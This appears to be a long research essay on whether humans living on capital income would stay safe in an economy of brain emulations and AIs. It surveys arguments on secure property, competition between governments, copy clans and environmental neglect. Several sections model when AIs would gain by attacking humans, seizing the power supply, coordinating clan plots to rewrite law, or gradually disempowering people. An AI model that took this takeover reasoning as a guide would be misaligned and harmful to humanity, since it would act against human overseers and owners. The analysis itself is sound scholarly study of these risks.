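If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. The AIs therefore attack in either case, and humans reason the same way. Both sides attack and get a total of 2,000, when they could have had 6,000 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. The result depends on the order of the payoffs, and therefore on the assumption that striking first is better than having to defend.

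Threats of punishment don't help, because the AIs already expect to be shut down. A right not to be deleted might help. If the law made humans treat obedient AIs somewhat better, it could shift a payoff of 1,500 from humans to AIs when only humans are aggressive. The AIs would then do better to obey than to fight. But this solution can fail if the payoffs change slightly. If a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to stop the AIs from fighting, leaving humans with at most 2,999. Humans would do better to leave the AIs alone, and the AIs would then attack. Humans could also revoke such a right.

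A contract not to fight wouldn't work either, because nobody could sue after losing the war. Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs make ordinary contracts instead. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. In their model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of 3. A party who breaks the contract owes damages, so both do better to keep it. For this to work, AIs must be able to own what they earn and to sue anyone who harms them or their property, as corporations already can.

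The players can now trade repeatedly, while a successful attack yields 5,000 once and ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. This makes peace the best response to peace, but attack is still the best response to attack, so each side needs to know what the other intends. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting the rights would credibly show that humans intend to trade.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that people and AIs value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean more trades, but this holds only for very small discounts. If each trade counts for a fraction d less than the one before it, an endless series is worth 3/d, which is more than 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. With a larger discount, attacking yields more than trading, however long the trading lasts.

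### An owner with no work to sell

A chance that trade will soon end lowers the value of future trade, just as discounting does. At one trade a day, peace in the model requires that humans expect to remain useful for another four and a half years, which is longer than the whole em era in Hanson's forecast. The payoffs are schematic, and fast AIs might trade far more often than once a day, so this figure is not an estimate of how long peace would last. But the model shows that the prospect of humans becoming useless can end the peace early. An end date that both sides could foresee would be worse, because each would want to attack just before the other did.

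Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would not keep humans safe once humans had nothing to offer. They expect that point to come later than many people think, because comparative advantage could keep people employed even if AIs did every job better. For example, an AI that could maintain its own servers might still hire people to do it, so that it could use its computing time for something more valuable.

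Whether shared law would protect human property depends on which resource the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips, so an AI that is short of chips can gain by hiring people and paying them in food or energy. But people need energy to live. If an AI is short of energy and can do the same work with less of it than people use, feeding human workers wastes energy. Salib and Goldstein write that such an AI would have strong reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

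Ems would be short of both, and a human's food alone takes several times as much power as the em in the earlier example. Abundant fusion power might ease the shortage, as Salib and Goldstein suggest, but an economy that doubles every month would soon use up any fixed supply.

Hanson's retirees have a further problem because they live on rent and dividends. In Salib and Goldstein's model, peace is the better choice because killing a worker destroys the work she would have done. A landlord's land is still there after her death, so ems who took it would lose nothing she produced and would stop paying rent. Humans could sell the land, but the gain from moving it to a better user comes only once. Repeated trade therefore gives ems little reason to spare a human who only owns things. The case for her safety depends on Hanson's and Grace's arguments that other ems would defend her claims to keep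 their own secure.

The destruction caused by war could also protect humans. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what is left. Each can then expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a settlement that gave each side more than 40%. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 95%, they could expect 76% and humans only 4%. Both sides would still prefer a settlement that left humans with between 4% and 24%. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that humans could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips if they were about to lose. But an AI that could win with almost no losses or risk would have no reason to settle. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs considered for rights are that strong.

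### One side or many

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, which leaves out the bystanders on whom Grace relies. They defend this simplification for copies that have identical goals and can coordinate. Hanson denies that AIs in general would naturally form one side. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't think of themselves as a side and have little in common to fight for. Ems would compete with other ems for work, customers and loans, and an em creditor could have more in common with a human creditor than with the ems who owe it money. Future conflicts might well divide creditors from debtors, or one city from another, with humans and ems on both sides.

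Copying makes it harder to rely on shared law to protect human property. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce without oversight, because the incentive to trade might disappear if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. An em economy depends on copying, so their safeguard would slow or prevent the growth that is supposed to make human investors rich.

Hanson's answer is to bring ems into ordinary society. In 1994 he advised people to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, instead of trying to delay or segregate them. Grace's argument gives humans a self-interested reason to follow this advice. She thinks separate laws for humans and robots would be a terrible mistake, because they would create the clear division between groups that robbers need. Trade and friendship between humans and robots would make it harder to guess who would side with whom.

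Some evidence from human conflicts supports Hanson's argument. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is especially relevant to people who plan to live on investments, although both groups in it were human and neither had become economically useless. Salib and Goldstein also quote a history of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants from families that had converted from Judaism. Creditors could not recover loans from a merchant in prison, so foreigners became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese. Hanson's argument predicts this damage to credit, but the damage didn't stop the seizures.

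Ems and humans could live far apart and still share a legal system. If humans held their wealth through the same funds as ems, robbers would first have to work out which shares belonged to humans. A public register of biological owners would remove that obstacle. Uploaded people with living spouses, ems running at human speed, and humans with extensive electronic additions to their brains would also make the two groups harder to separate.

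The difference in speed may be the hardest thing for a shared legal system to accommodate. A judge who took a month over a case would keep a typical em waiting for a subjective lifetime. Ems would surely want faster courts, and if they set up their own, humans could end up under a separate law because ems were unwilling to wait for them. To stay under the same law, humans would need em lawyers and trustees to act for them in the fast courts, and a way to check what those agents did.

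## The view that competition would erode the law

Even a law that no conspiracy could break might change through ordinary politics. Several critics expect competition to change it, because governments, firms and clans that keep protecting idle human owners would lose ground to those that stop. This could happen without anyone hating humans or plotting against them.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge takes this view in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He thinks humans could live on the output of an AI economy simply by owning it, and that this may be close to the best available outcome from a purely human perspective. But he doesn't expect this to happen by default in a competitive economy, even if humans start out with all the capital. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post agrees that humanity will probably lose power even under strict regulation, and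 adds that a peaceful loss of power isn't necessarily bad.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the question both with and without secure property. Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* is about multipolar worlds, in which many agents hold power and none controls the rest. According to Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom supposes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, under light regulation and strong property rights. Capital then earns all the income, people who own capital become very rich, and the others may live on charity or redistribution. Strong property rights are a premise of that argument, so it is not evidence that they would last.

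*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) compares minds that spend some of their resources on friendship, art and play with minds that spend everything on growth. Retired humans clearly belong in the first group, though Bostrom's concern isn't with biology, since he thinks a conscious mind matters equally on neurons or silicon. He points out that minds in this group could hold a shrinking fraction of the world's wealth and still live undisturbed, which is what Hanson predicts for humans. But he questions whether they could, in the long run, stop their competitors from taking their property as well.

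### Governments that grow faster

Bostrom argues that no state acting alone could favour its less productive residents for long. A state that taxes the fastest-growing part of its economy to support them falls behind a rival that doesn't, and the rival eventually becomes strong enough to overrun it. A government that sees this coming may cut its protection of these residents before any rival threatens it.

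Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applies similar reasoning to laws about ems. If economies double within weeks, a country that allows a more productive kind of em could soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries would have to drop their restrictions or accept that it could disarm them.

How far a protective government falls behind depends on what the protection costs. Suppose two regions start with equal capital, and capital doubles every month when its owners reinvest all their returns. In one region, human owners keep their property and spend a fifth of their returns. The other region seizes human property on the first day and reinvests everything. If humans owned a fraction s of the capital at the start, then after t months the region that seized it is larger than the other by a factor of

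1 / (1 − s + s · 2^(−0.2t))

If humans owned 90% of the capital, this factor is 3.7 after one year and 7.6 after two. It never reaches 10, because the tenth that belonged to ems in the protective region keeps growing at full speed however much the humans spend. If humans owned half, the factor never reaches two. A tenfold lead could easily decide a war, but tolerating idle owners sets a region back by a limited amount, and the setback is smaller the later the comparison begins.

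A rule that slows all investment eventually does more damage. If a tax on copying lengthens a region's doubling time from 1 month to 1.1, an untaxed rival's economy doubles in size relative to the region's every 11 months. At the present doubling time of 15 years, the same 10% handicap would take 165 years to have that effect. So policies meant to protect humans may put a state at a greater competitive disadvantage than the humans themselves do.

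The calculation also assumes that the seizure frightens nobody else. Em investors might well move their money, and in Hanson's account ems themselves can travel over ordinary communication lines. If fear made the economy of the region that seized human property take a fifth longer to double, the region would lose its advantage in about eight months. If the economy took only a tenth longer, the region would stay ahead for nearly three years, longer than Hanson expects the em era to last. So the reply that no jurisdiction can risk alarming investors is a good one if they are easily alarmed. The reply depends on competition between jurisdictions, because it works only while investors have somewhere else to go.

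It works less well when a government wants something that money can't quickly replace. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a period in which humans and autonomous AIs both own capital, with the human share gradually vanishing. The two economies share one planet, so they may conflict over energy, land and minerals. Sufficiently capable AIs might then disregard human property and set human incomes at any level they liked, possibly zero. Growiec and colleagues give no probability for this, and they go on to survey policies for a world in which it doesn't happen.

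### Governments that no longer need people

Governments now depend on human workers for taxes and on human soldiers and officials to enforce their decisions, so even a selfish ruler has reasons to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI able to replace labour would weaken these incentives and make those who already hold power more effective and harder to dislodge. The essay focuses less on inequality among people than on the position of humanity as a whole, and its definition of capital includes data centres and factories as well as money.

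In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that they expect people to lose influence as machines outcompete them in nearly every social role, even if AI improves only gradually and no AIs conspire to take power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply, divides this case into three parts: humans lose their economic role, they lose their influence over culture, and the state stops serving its citizens. The reply calls the economic part unconvincing as stated, because a small fraction of humans would still earn a large income from their assets.

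That objection is right about income, but it assumes that the state will keep letting the owners collect it. A government would still get tax revenue from human owners, but it has less reason to please landlords than workers, because workers can strike or emigrate with their skills, while landlords can't take their land with them.

The owners might also have few human allies. In the LessWrong discussion of Millidge's post, one commenter says that 7% of American tax returns include rental income and estimates that somewhat more than 1% of the country could easily live on land rents. If most people have no such income when wages collapse, they may be the first to vote for taking it from those who do.

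Voting becomes a problem once people can buy copies. Hanson thought in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, and noted that a large copy family would have obvious candidates to represent it in a legislature. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* lists three things many people want: a vote for everyone, freedom for almost everyone to reproduce, and elections that nobody can buy. Keeping all three would be hard. At the $57 a year in the earlier illustration, running 100 million extra voters for the week of an election would cost about $110 million.

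Humans could keep their majority by refusing ems the vote. They would then pass laws for a country in which ems paid most of the taxes and staffed the police and the army. Another commenter expects people to avoid the problem by denying virtual minds personhood, but Hanson thought that treating uploads as property might be especially unwise, because it could provoke them to revolt.

### Losing property without a theft

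Bostrom thinks some robbery could be open, as in a coup, and some could take the form of legislation that unfairly favours the more powerful side. He adds that the weaker side could also steal, but on balance he expects resources to flow towards the more productive.

Not every unfair rule would ruin a human owner, because people can easily bear small losses in a boom. If human wealth doubles every 1.25 months, as in the earlier table, and a fund manager takes a fee of 2% a month, then after a year an investor has 78% of what she would have had without the fee. That is still about 600 times her original investment.

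Rules that divert the growth itself are much worse for owners. Suppose a firm doubles in value every month, and each month its directors double the number of shares and give the new ones to its managers. The share price never rises. After a year, the original owners, who once held the whole firm, own 1/4,096 of it. Company law could permit every step, and the owners would still have all their original shares.

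Inflation can do the same to people who hold money or bonds. If prices doubled every month, an income fixed in dollars would buy 1/4,096 as much after a year. Growiec and colleagues point out that a basic income fixed in money terms would soon be irrelevant even in an ordinary growing economy. They also expect owners of capital to lobby for payments that rise more slowly than output, so a benefit might remain in law long after it had become too small to matter.

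A rule that treats ems and humans identically on paper can still harm humans. Suppose a court gives every owner thirty days to answer a challenge to her title, measured in the time that a typical em experiences. That is 43 minutes of clock time, so a human owner could lose her house while she slept.

Hanson's comparison with pensioners is fairly persuasive about dilution and inflation, because both would ruin retired ems along with retired humans. It is much less persuasive about the 43-minute deadline, which would not hurt fast owners. Human property would be safest under rules that could not be abused without hurting many ems, and least safe under rules that depend on speed, a biological body or physical presence.

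### Contracts with cleverer parties

Some critics expect minds much cleverer than humans to take people's property by means that are already legal, such as manipulative advertising, small print and lobbying. The law would not have to change, because owners can sign their property away.

The blogger Scott Alexander worries about what happens when owners no longer understand their firms. In *Ascended Economy?*, he imagines a company making batteries for electric cars that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program. Each change raises profits. Eventually an automated fund owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. This economy grows fast, like Hanson's, but has no human-like ems.

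Alexander thinks humans should still be the "stockholders of last resort" in such an economy. People paid for the first companies, so however many firms own other firms, the chain of ownership should end with a human. But the companies may not fully carry out their owners' intentions. If each layer of management carries out 99% of what the layer above wants, the hundredth layer carries out only about 37% of what the owners want.

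Regulation might not correct this. Companies already find loopholes or take over their regulators, and Alexander expects superhuman firms to be better at both. A program built to maximise shareholder value might kill many of the shareholders in the process. He is unsure about all this. He doubts the future will look like his scenario, because he expects superintelligent AI to emerge from a laboratory before anyone has built an economy around it. He also thinks automated firms might create a rule of law among themselves to protect growth, but he doesn't know whether it would protect people.

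A human owner could hire a full-time em lawyer to negotiate for her for $228 a year, at the top of the wage range in the earlier illustration, and the lawyer could be as clever as anyone on the other side. But she would have difficulty knowing whether the lawyer was loyal. Hanson suggested that a large clan of identical lawyers would have an advantage in building a reputation, since clients could judge each copy by the others. A clan with a million clients would lose a lot of business if it became known for cheating one of them. That protection weakens as human business shrinks, because a clan that cheated only humans might keep nearly all its other clients.

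The opposite prediction also depends heavily on those advisers. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander describes an argument from the blog No Set Gauge that inequality will freeze after AI takes over all labour, because everyone will have roughly equally good AI investment advisers and all fortunes will therefore grow at the same rate. If the advisers were that good and that loyal, human owners would have little to fear from contracts, but people who started with nothing would be stuck with nothing, however fast the economy grew.

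### Clans that act as one

Grace's case for stable law relies on there being many agents who can't easily plot in secret. But Shulman describes clans that could, which he calls superorganisms. These are groups of related ems, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

A superorganism would have large economic advantages. It could save a copy of a worker at her most alert, run that copy for an hour, then delete it and start a fresh one, so that nobody worked while tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. The superorganism could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best student as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

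Most people would refuse to live like this, but a clan needs only one original who would agree. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Someone who believes this might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. With wages at subsistence, even a modest advantage would let that person's copies outbid other ems for the hardware they need to exist.

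Such a clan could fill an army, a police force and a civil service with people who share the same motives. Experience might change their loyalties, but the clan could replace each copy with the saved original before that happened. In the earlier illustration, a plot of 500 independent recruits, each with a 1% chance of informing, almost always leaked. If the 500 are copies who would all make the same choice, the chance of a leak is 1%. A few such clans could agree to rewrite the law without persuading a large and suspicious public.

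Superorganisms would also be less afraid of war. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could restore its lost members from saved copies on hardware built with the spoils. Losses that would make ordinary opponents settle, such as the destruction of a chip factory, would still harm it, but mass death might not deter it.

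Clans might not stay so united. Hanson expected a member of a million-copy family to try harder to be different from the others, including in her values. Shulman's superorganisms avoid this by deleting copies before they drift far, which is practical for short jobs but harder for a judge or a general who has to remember years of work. The law could also have the wrong effect and unite clans further. Hanson mentions the option of holding every copy responsible for the acts of any one of them, which would give copies a strong reason to supervise each other and act together.

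Like Hanson, Bostrom doubts that a struggle for resources would divide the world into two camps. He adds that advanced minds might be able to prove that they were permanently committed to an ally. Some of the less productive minds could then join the winning side on good terms and stay safe forever. Humans would find it harder than ems would to prove their commitment, because biological brains are harder to inspect than software. Bostrom regards even a successful alliance as a wasteful and risky way to reach a peace that everyone could have agreed to at the start.

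### Taxes and shares for everyone

Proposed remedies differ in how much they depend on restraining competition. Hanson's tax on uploads and their copies depends on it heavily. A small tax might cost a country little, but ems could leave to escape a large one.

Giving people capital in advance avoids part of the difficulty. A proposal quoted in *Superintelligence 17* would have the government buy every citizen a diversified portfolio of shares at the age of 18, with a temporary ban on selling so that nobody could spend it all at once. If automation cut the value of people's work, their dividends would make up for it. A country could do this before ems existed, without any other country's permission.

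Growiec and colleagues discuss a related policy, universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the income from capital. They argue that people must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. The payments would rise automatically with the capital stock, unlike a basic income whose rate politicians have to adjust. The policy might also avoid the very high capital taxes that drive investment abroad. Growiec and colleagues still think it would work better with international coordination, since firms could try to move before they had to hand over shares. One proposal they cite would base each firm's contribution on its sales in the country, so that firms couldn't avoid contributing by moving their headquarters. These contributions would presumably raise less as human customers became a smaller part of the market.

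Capital endowments solve the problem of people who start with nothing, but the new owners would face the same dangers as existing owners. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether ems qualify. If every new em received $10,000, anyone could create a copy that cost $57 a year to run and collect the money. Bostrom argues that a guaranteed income for ems who could copy themselves freely would quickly go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew.

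A government could reserve the endowment for biological humans, but Grace thinks that kind of line between humans and ems would make it easier to rob humans. Bostrom's alternative in *Superintelligence* is for parents to provide the resources for their own offspring. Applied to ems, this rule would treat everyone alike and stop people from draining the common fund. But it would also make every copy more expensive, as a tax on copying would, so a country that adopted it alone would grow more slowly.

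Growiec and colleagues report that several economists favour taxing land because nobody can move it abroad. But if humans live on rent while ems do the work, a land tax would fall heavily on humans, who would need a reliable share of the revenue to end up better off.

### Limits on copying, and who would enforce them

Some proposals restrict competition openly. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by Larsen and colleagues in which countries agree to keep AI-run industry in special economic zones and to cap the total number of robots and computing power. Firms would buy tradable permits at auction, and the revenue would fund a "Citizen's Dividend". The permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because a firm must buy them before it builds anything, but the cap would last only as long as the agreement between countries.

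Hanson thinks that without a world government or a strong agreement, a ban on uploads would only delay them until some country allowed them. He also thinks the delay would do harm, because computers would keep improving in the meantime, making the change more sudden and giving the first few people to be copied a bigger lead over everyone else. Even a world government might miss secret copying. At his estimate of 16 watts each, a thousand ems would draw 16 kilowatts, about as much as two electric showers, so inspectors couldn't rely on electricity bills to find them.

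Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this kind of evolution. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a self-enforcing moral code. Because it would have no outside competitors, it could support people who don't maximise growth. It might, for example, guarantee that property rights are enforced and limit what some agents may own. Bostrom suggests that better surveillance and lie detection could help bring a singleton about, but warns that an oppressive one could become global and permanent.

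Shulman explains how ems might enforce a treaty between governments that distrust each other. Each inspection team would include copies from every ruling clan, running inside open software that all sides could check for tampering. Any member could raise the alarm. The inspectors would protect legitimate secrets by sending only short, public messages and by regularly returning to an earlier saved state, forgetting what they had seen. The clans that weaken Grace's argument would therefore also make a worldwide limit on copying more practical.

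Shulman imagines a country where a trusted copy watches each of the other residents. At $57 per person, watching eight billion humans would cost about $456 billion a year, and watching the ems would add far more. He says such a system could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

Humans would have to trust the people who ran a government with no rivals, or the ems who had replaced those people. Investors would have nowhere else to go, so the government could seize human property without driving them away, as a competing government would. The worldwide limits that make heavy taxes on copying safe would remove one of the better reasons for a government to leave human owners alone. People who wanted both the limits and secure property would need guarantees for their property before such a government formed, while they still owned enough to bargain with.

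## The view that emulations would have no stake in a living Earth

Some critics expect human landowners to keep legal title to their land but lose the rain, clean air and mild summers that make it worth living on. They expect this to happen without theft or dislike of humans. People protect the surroundings they depend on, and ems would depend on very little of the living world. The Future of Life Institute describes Hanson's ems as minds that think and feel as people do but have no biological needs.

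The damage would be an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. Today, a factory owner and the officials who inspect her chimneys breathe the same air as her neighbours. If ems owned and inspected the factory, the smoke would not make any of them ill.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe a scenario of this kind as a possibility, not a forecast. Robots gain legal rights, outnumber human voters and become the main producers and consumers. In one region after another, solar panels and other equipment for machines become more profitable than crops. In some places pollution rises to levels that poison people but not machines. Humans protest, but they have neither votes nor money, and the moral case for preserving them has little political influence. Most of them starve within a few years after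 farming ends.

Machines do kill some of the protesters in the story. The story also differs from Hanson's forecast because only a tiny fraction of its humans still own anything that matters to the economy. Hanson's wealthy retirees could refuse to sell their fields, but they couldn't stop the wind from carrying pollution onto them, so the pollution in the story could ruin rich humans as well as poor ones.

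*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, quotes him as writing that "the long-run prospects for the natural world look poor". He thinks the economies that follow the em era could fill the Earth within a few decades.

### What each needs from the planet

Besides electricity, ems need the hardware, cooling and buildings that their wages pay for, and Hanson adds communication in a comment on Econlib. The hardware is made with metals and needs rooms without much dust or damp. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for letting AI agents trade with one another, therefore overstates its case when it claims that machines need only electricity.

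| | A human needs | An em needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 100 to 120 watts, as food | Electricity from any source |
| Air | About a fifth oxygen, with little poison | Little dust or corrosive gas |
| Water | Fresh, and most of it for crops | Cold, but salt water will do |
| Temperature | Summers that people and crops can survive | Hardware within its working range |
| Materials | Elements that living things recycle | Metals and other mined materials |
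| Ground | Fertile soil and safe buildings | Firm ground with little vibration |

Cool water is the clearest interest that ems and humans share, because a warm river cools a data centre poorly and also harms fish and farms. But according to Reason, Hanson expects em cities to be near the poles and the sea, with the first perhaps in Norway. Ems whose hardware was cooled by a fjord would lose nothing if the rivers that irrigate India ran dry.

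Ems could also tolerate far more heat than people can. Hanson suggests that the water leaving an em city's cooling pipes might be nearly boiling, which would mean the hardware was that hot too. Sweating stops cooling a person at about 35°C in fully humid air. Hot weather would raise the ems' cooling bills, but only long after it had begun to kill people.

Stable ground matters to both humans and ems, and perhaps more to ems. Hanson expects em buildings to resist earthquakes less well than ours, so ems would have good reason to stop any mining or drilling that caused tremors near a city. Ems on the coast would also dislike floods. However, Hanson expects em buildings to be short-lived, which gives their owners little reason to worry about slow changes. The sea now rises about 4 millimetres a year, which an em running a thousand times faster than a human would experience as 4 millimetres in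 a thousand years.

Ems and humans would need different things from the air. Hydrogen sulphide can corrode the copper and silver in electronics at a few parts per billion, but people can work in air that contains a thousand times as much. Carbon monoxide, which kills people, does not harm chips. Ems could also filter the air that enters their buildings and ignore the air outside. For humans, poison, heat and hunger would become dangerous long before a lack of oxygen did. If plants stopped producing oxygen tomorrow, human breathing alone would take more than 30,000 years to lower its share of the air from 21% to 19.5%.

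*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) points out that human bodies consist of easily available elements that move in nearly closed cycles, while most machines use non-renewable materials that are steadily running out. The paper suggests that scarcity might therefore keep some humans in work. But an economy that keeps building machines also has to keep mining, which damages the landscape. Ems might need less metal if they ran on the nanomechanical computers behind Hanson's 16-watt estimate, which are designed to be made mostly of carbon. Coal could supply that carbon for a long time, but if ems took it from the air, they would compete with plants.

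Ems differ from humans most in not needing food, so an em landowner could replace crops with solar panels without going hungry. A hectare of wheat at the world's average yield feeds about 14 people. In a cloudy country, the same hectare covered with solar panels would produce about 50 kilowatts on average, enough to run some 1,500 ems at 16 watts each, plus another 16 watts each for cooling.

Ems and humans might also live apart because their needs differ. Ems have no use for soil or rain, so they could settle deserts and leave farmland alone. Hanson suggested in 1994 that tiny uploads might live underwater to keep cool. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), high land prices have already led people to build skyscrapers, and might eventually lead machines to settle beyond the Earth.

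This is a good reason for optimism if growth is slow, but a poor one if the economy doubles every month. If em cities began at 100 square kilometres, as in the earlier illustration, and spread only over deserts, bare rock and ice, they would fill that land during the 19th month, about two months sooner than they would fill all the land on Earth. By then, their smoke would also have reached the farmland.

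### Scenery and selection

Ems might protect nature because they like it, even if they don't need it. They would start with human tastes, but Hanson expects them to get most of their countryside in virtual reality, and *The Age of Em* lists ems as less "connected to nature" than people today.

Real countryside would suit ems badly. To an em at the typical speed, a leaf's three-second fall would seem to take 50 minutes, and spring would seem to last 250 years. The em could slow to human speed for an hour's walk, but its colleagues would live through six weeks in the meantime. Hanson thought in 1994 that many uploads might find comfort among tiny, familiar-looking trees and houses, under an artificial sun that rose and set about 260 times a day, none of which would require a real forest.

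*The Age of Em* gives another reason to expect ems to care less. People in rich nations value nature, leisure and tolerance more, while people in poor nations put more value on security, tradition and hard work. Since em incomes would fall to near subsistence, Hanson expects their values to move towards those of poor farmers. The comparison may not hold, because poverty among humans comes with hunger and disease, and Hanson says ems need not suffer either.

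Selection could further weaken emulations' taste for real nature, because it removes what Hanson (1994) called "frills", consumption that adds too little to long-term productivity. A real forest is a frill if a virtual one rests a worker equally well. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares such changes to the evolution of cave fish. Fish that move into a dark cave don't lose their eyes at once, but over many generations those that spend no energy on growing eyes outcompete the others.

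How quickly this happens depends on how much the taste costs. If two lineages of ems are equally good at everything, but one gives away 1% of its wealth every month to preserve forests, after two years it will have 79% as much wealth as the other. If it gives away 10% a month, it will have 8% as much. A taste for nature that costs little could therefore easily outlast the em era, while an expensive one would almost disappear.

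The choice of whom to scan may matter more than this gradual selection. Caplan asks on Econlib why employers wouldn't copy only the most "robot-like" humans, contented workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, most people who love forests would never be copied. But some workaholics love forests too, and an employer has no reason to reject them for it unless it makes them less productive.

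Ems might also preserve nature to show off. Bostrom points out that many animals and people display their quality by wasting resources, as a peacock does with its tail, and a rich clan might keep a wild valley for the same reason. He doubts we could rely on this, because many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which ems don't need in order to reproduce. An auditor could also certify a clan's wealth more cheaply. A clan that still wanted to waste wealth could do so in other ways, and Bostrom cites the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their own wealth.

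Even ems who wanted wild places might not pay for them. Bostrom describes a million people who would all like some valuable way of life to survive, but each spends her money on something else because her own contribution would make hardly any difference. Large clans would reduce this problem because each would get a much larger share of the benefit than a single em would. If a thousand equal clans all valued a forest, each would get a thousandth of the benefit of saving it. A clan paying alone would still save the forest only if its total value to all ems were at least a thousand times the cost.

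### Gratitude and family ties

An early em's human memories and living relatives are the better reasons for hope. Hanson expects ems to feel gratitude towards humans, though not respect. He thinks the brain's complexity would make it hard to remove any major human capacity, so ems' inclinations, for example towards art or parenting, would more probably weaken than disappear. He expects features that support social life to be among the longest lasting, and gratitude seems to be one of them.

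Time would strain these ties. The first scans would destroy the brains they copied, so the earliest clans would have no living original to be grateful to. If a human mother took a minute to answer her em son, who ran about a thousand times faster, he would experience a wait of almost 17 hours. Some ems would have no memories of the human era, and Hanson lists this among the differences that would divide em society. But a clan that keeps making new workers from an old saved copy gives them that copy's memories of home, a way to preserve attachment that human families lack.

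Competition works against generosity that leaves the giver with fewer descendants. In Overcoming Bias' *On Evolved Values*, Hanson considers someone who builds a bridge for everybody and reproduces less in the long term as a result. The bridge helps civilisation, but tendencies like hers become rarer in later generations. The same applies to an em who gives up a profitable site so that humans can have clean air.

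Whether gratitude lasts therefore depends on what ems have to give up for it. Feeding humans would become a trivial expense as the economy grew, so ems could afford it even after a great deal of selection. Leaving the planet alone would become more expensive, because the value of what ems could build on empty land would rise with every doubling of the economy. Grateful ems might well go on feeding people while building over the fields and polluting the air. They could meet most obligations of gratitude by housing and feeding people in sealed buildings, but this would not protect the plants and animals outside.

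Generations of ems would also pass quickly. Caplan calculates on Econlib that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in one human year would be about 40%. The same arithmetic applies to an old forest, which survives only if every generation leaves it standing. His calculation treats each generation's decision as independent, which is too pessimistic if every generation consists of copies of the same few people. A clan that has refused to clear a forest fifty times will probably refuse again, unless the price has changed.

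### Retired ems

An em too old to compete for work can retire by running very slowly, which is cheap. *The Age of Em* says that the lifespans of humans and of these slow retirees depend mainly on the stability of em civilisation, because a collapse or a big revolution could kill both. Retirees therefore have a selfish reason to want the stability that humans also need, and that reason might survive competition better than gratitude to humans would.

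Slow ems would also notice gradual harm. An em running at a thousandth of human speed would experience a century as about five weeks, so a rising sea could easily threaten its home within the period it plans for. Retired ems might become allies of humans on that question. But they need electricity, cooling and honest courts from a stable civilisation, and they would be safe even if every wheat field failed, as long as the power stayed on.

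### A living reserve or a stored sample

Even ems with no fondness for nature might preserve other species to learn from them. Preserving them could pay for itself if studying their biology led to useful inventions.

Unfortunately, much of that knowledge would fit in storage. A genome takes up roughly a gigabyte, so those of nine million species would fit on about 300 of today's largest hard drives. Collecting the genomes would cost far more than storing them. A reader of Econlib's *Robin's answers to my three questions* (2016) doubts that humans could go extinct once ems exist, because anyone able to scan a brain could also assemble a human genome, make artificial sperm and egg cells, and bring humans back when wanted. That might preserve the species, but it would not help anyone alive when the crops failed. The new humans would also need air, food and somebody to raise them.

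A genome leaves out a great deal, such as what a whale calf learns from its mother and how thousands of kinds of microbe live together in soil. Scientists who wanted to study those things would need live animals and working ecosystems. A few reserves could still be enough, because scientists would learn much less from the tenth similar forest than from the first.

Sentiment might also lead emulations to preserve only a small sample of humanity. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay in The New Atlantis, describes a story about the future in which machines treat humans as outdated parents and some people survive in something like zoos or reservations. The essay calls nearly every part of that story problematic, but the story is a plausible enough picture of what fondness alone would preserve. A reserve for ten thousand people would satisfy a wish for humans to continue to exist,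 yet it would exclude almost everyone now alive.

### Workers with no human past

AI workers trained from scratch would need much the same power, cooling and metals as ems, and would have just as little need for wheat. Unlike ems, they would have no childhood memories and no relatives living on farms. Today's language models learn from human writing, much of which praises the natural world, but a system can describe nature beautifully without giving up anything to protect it.

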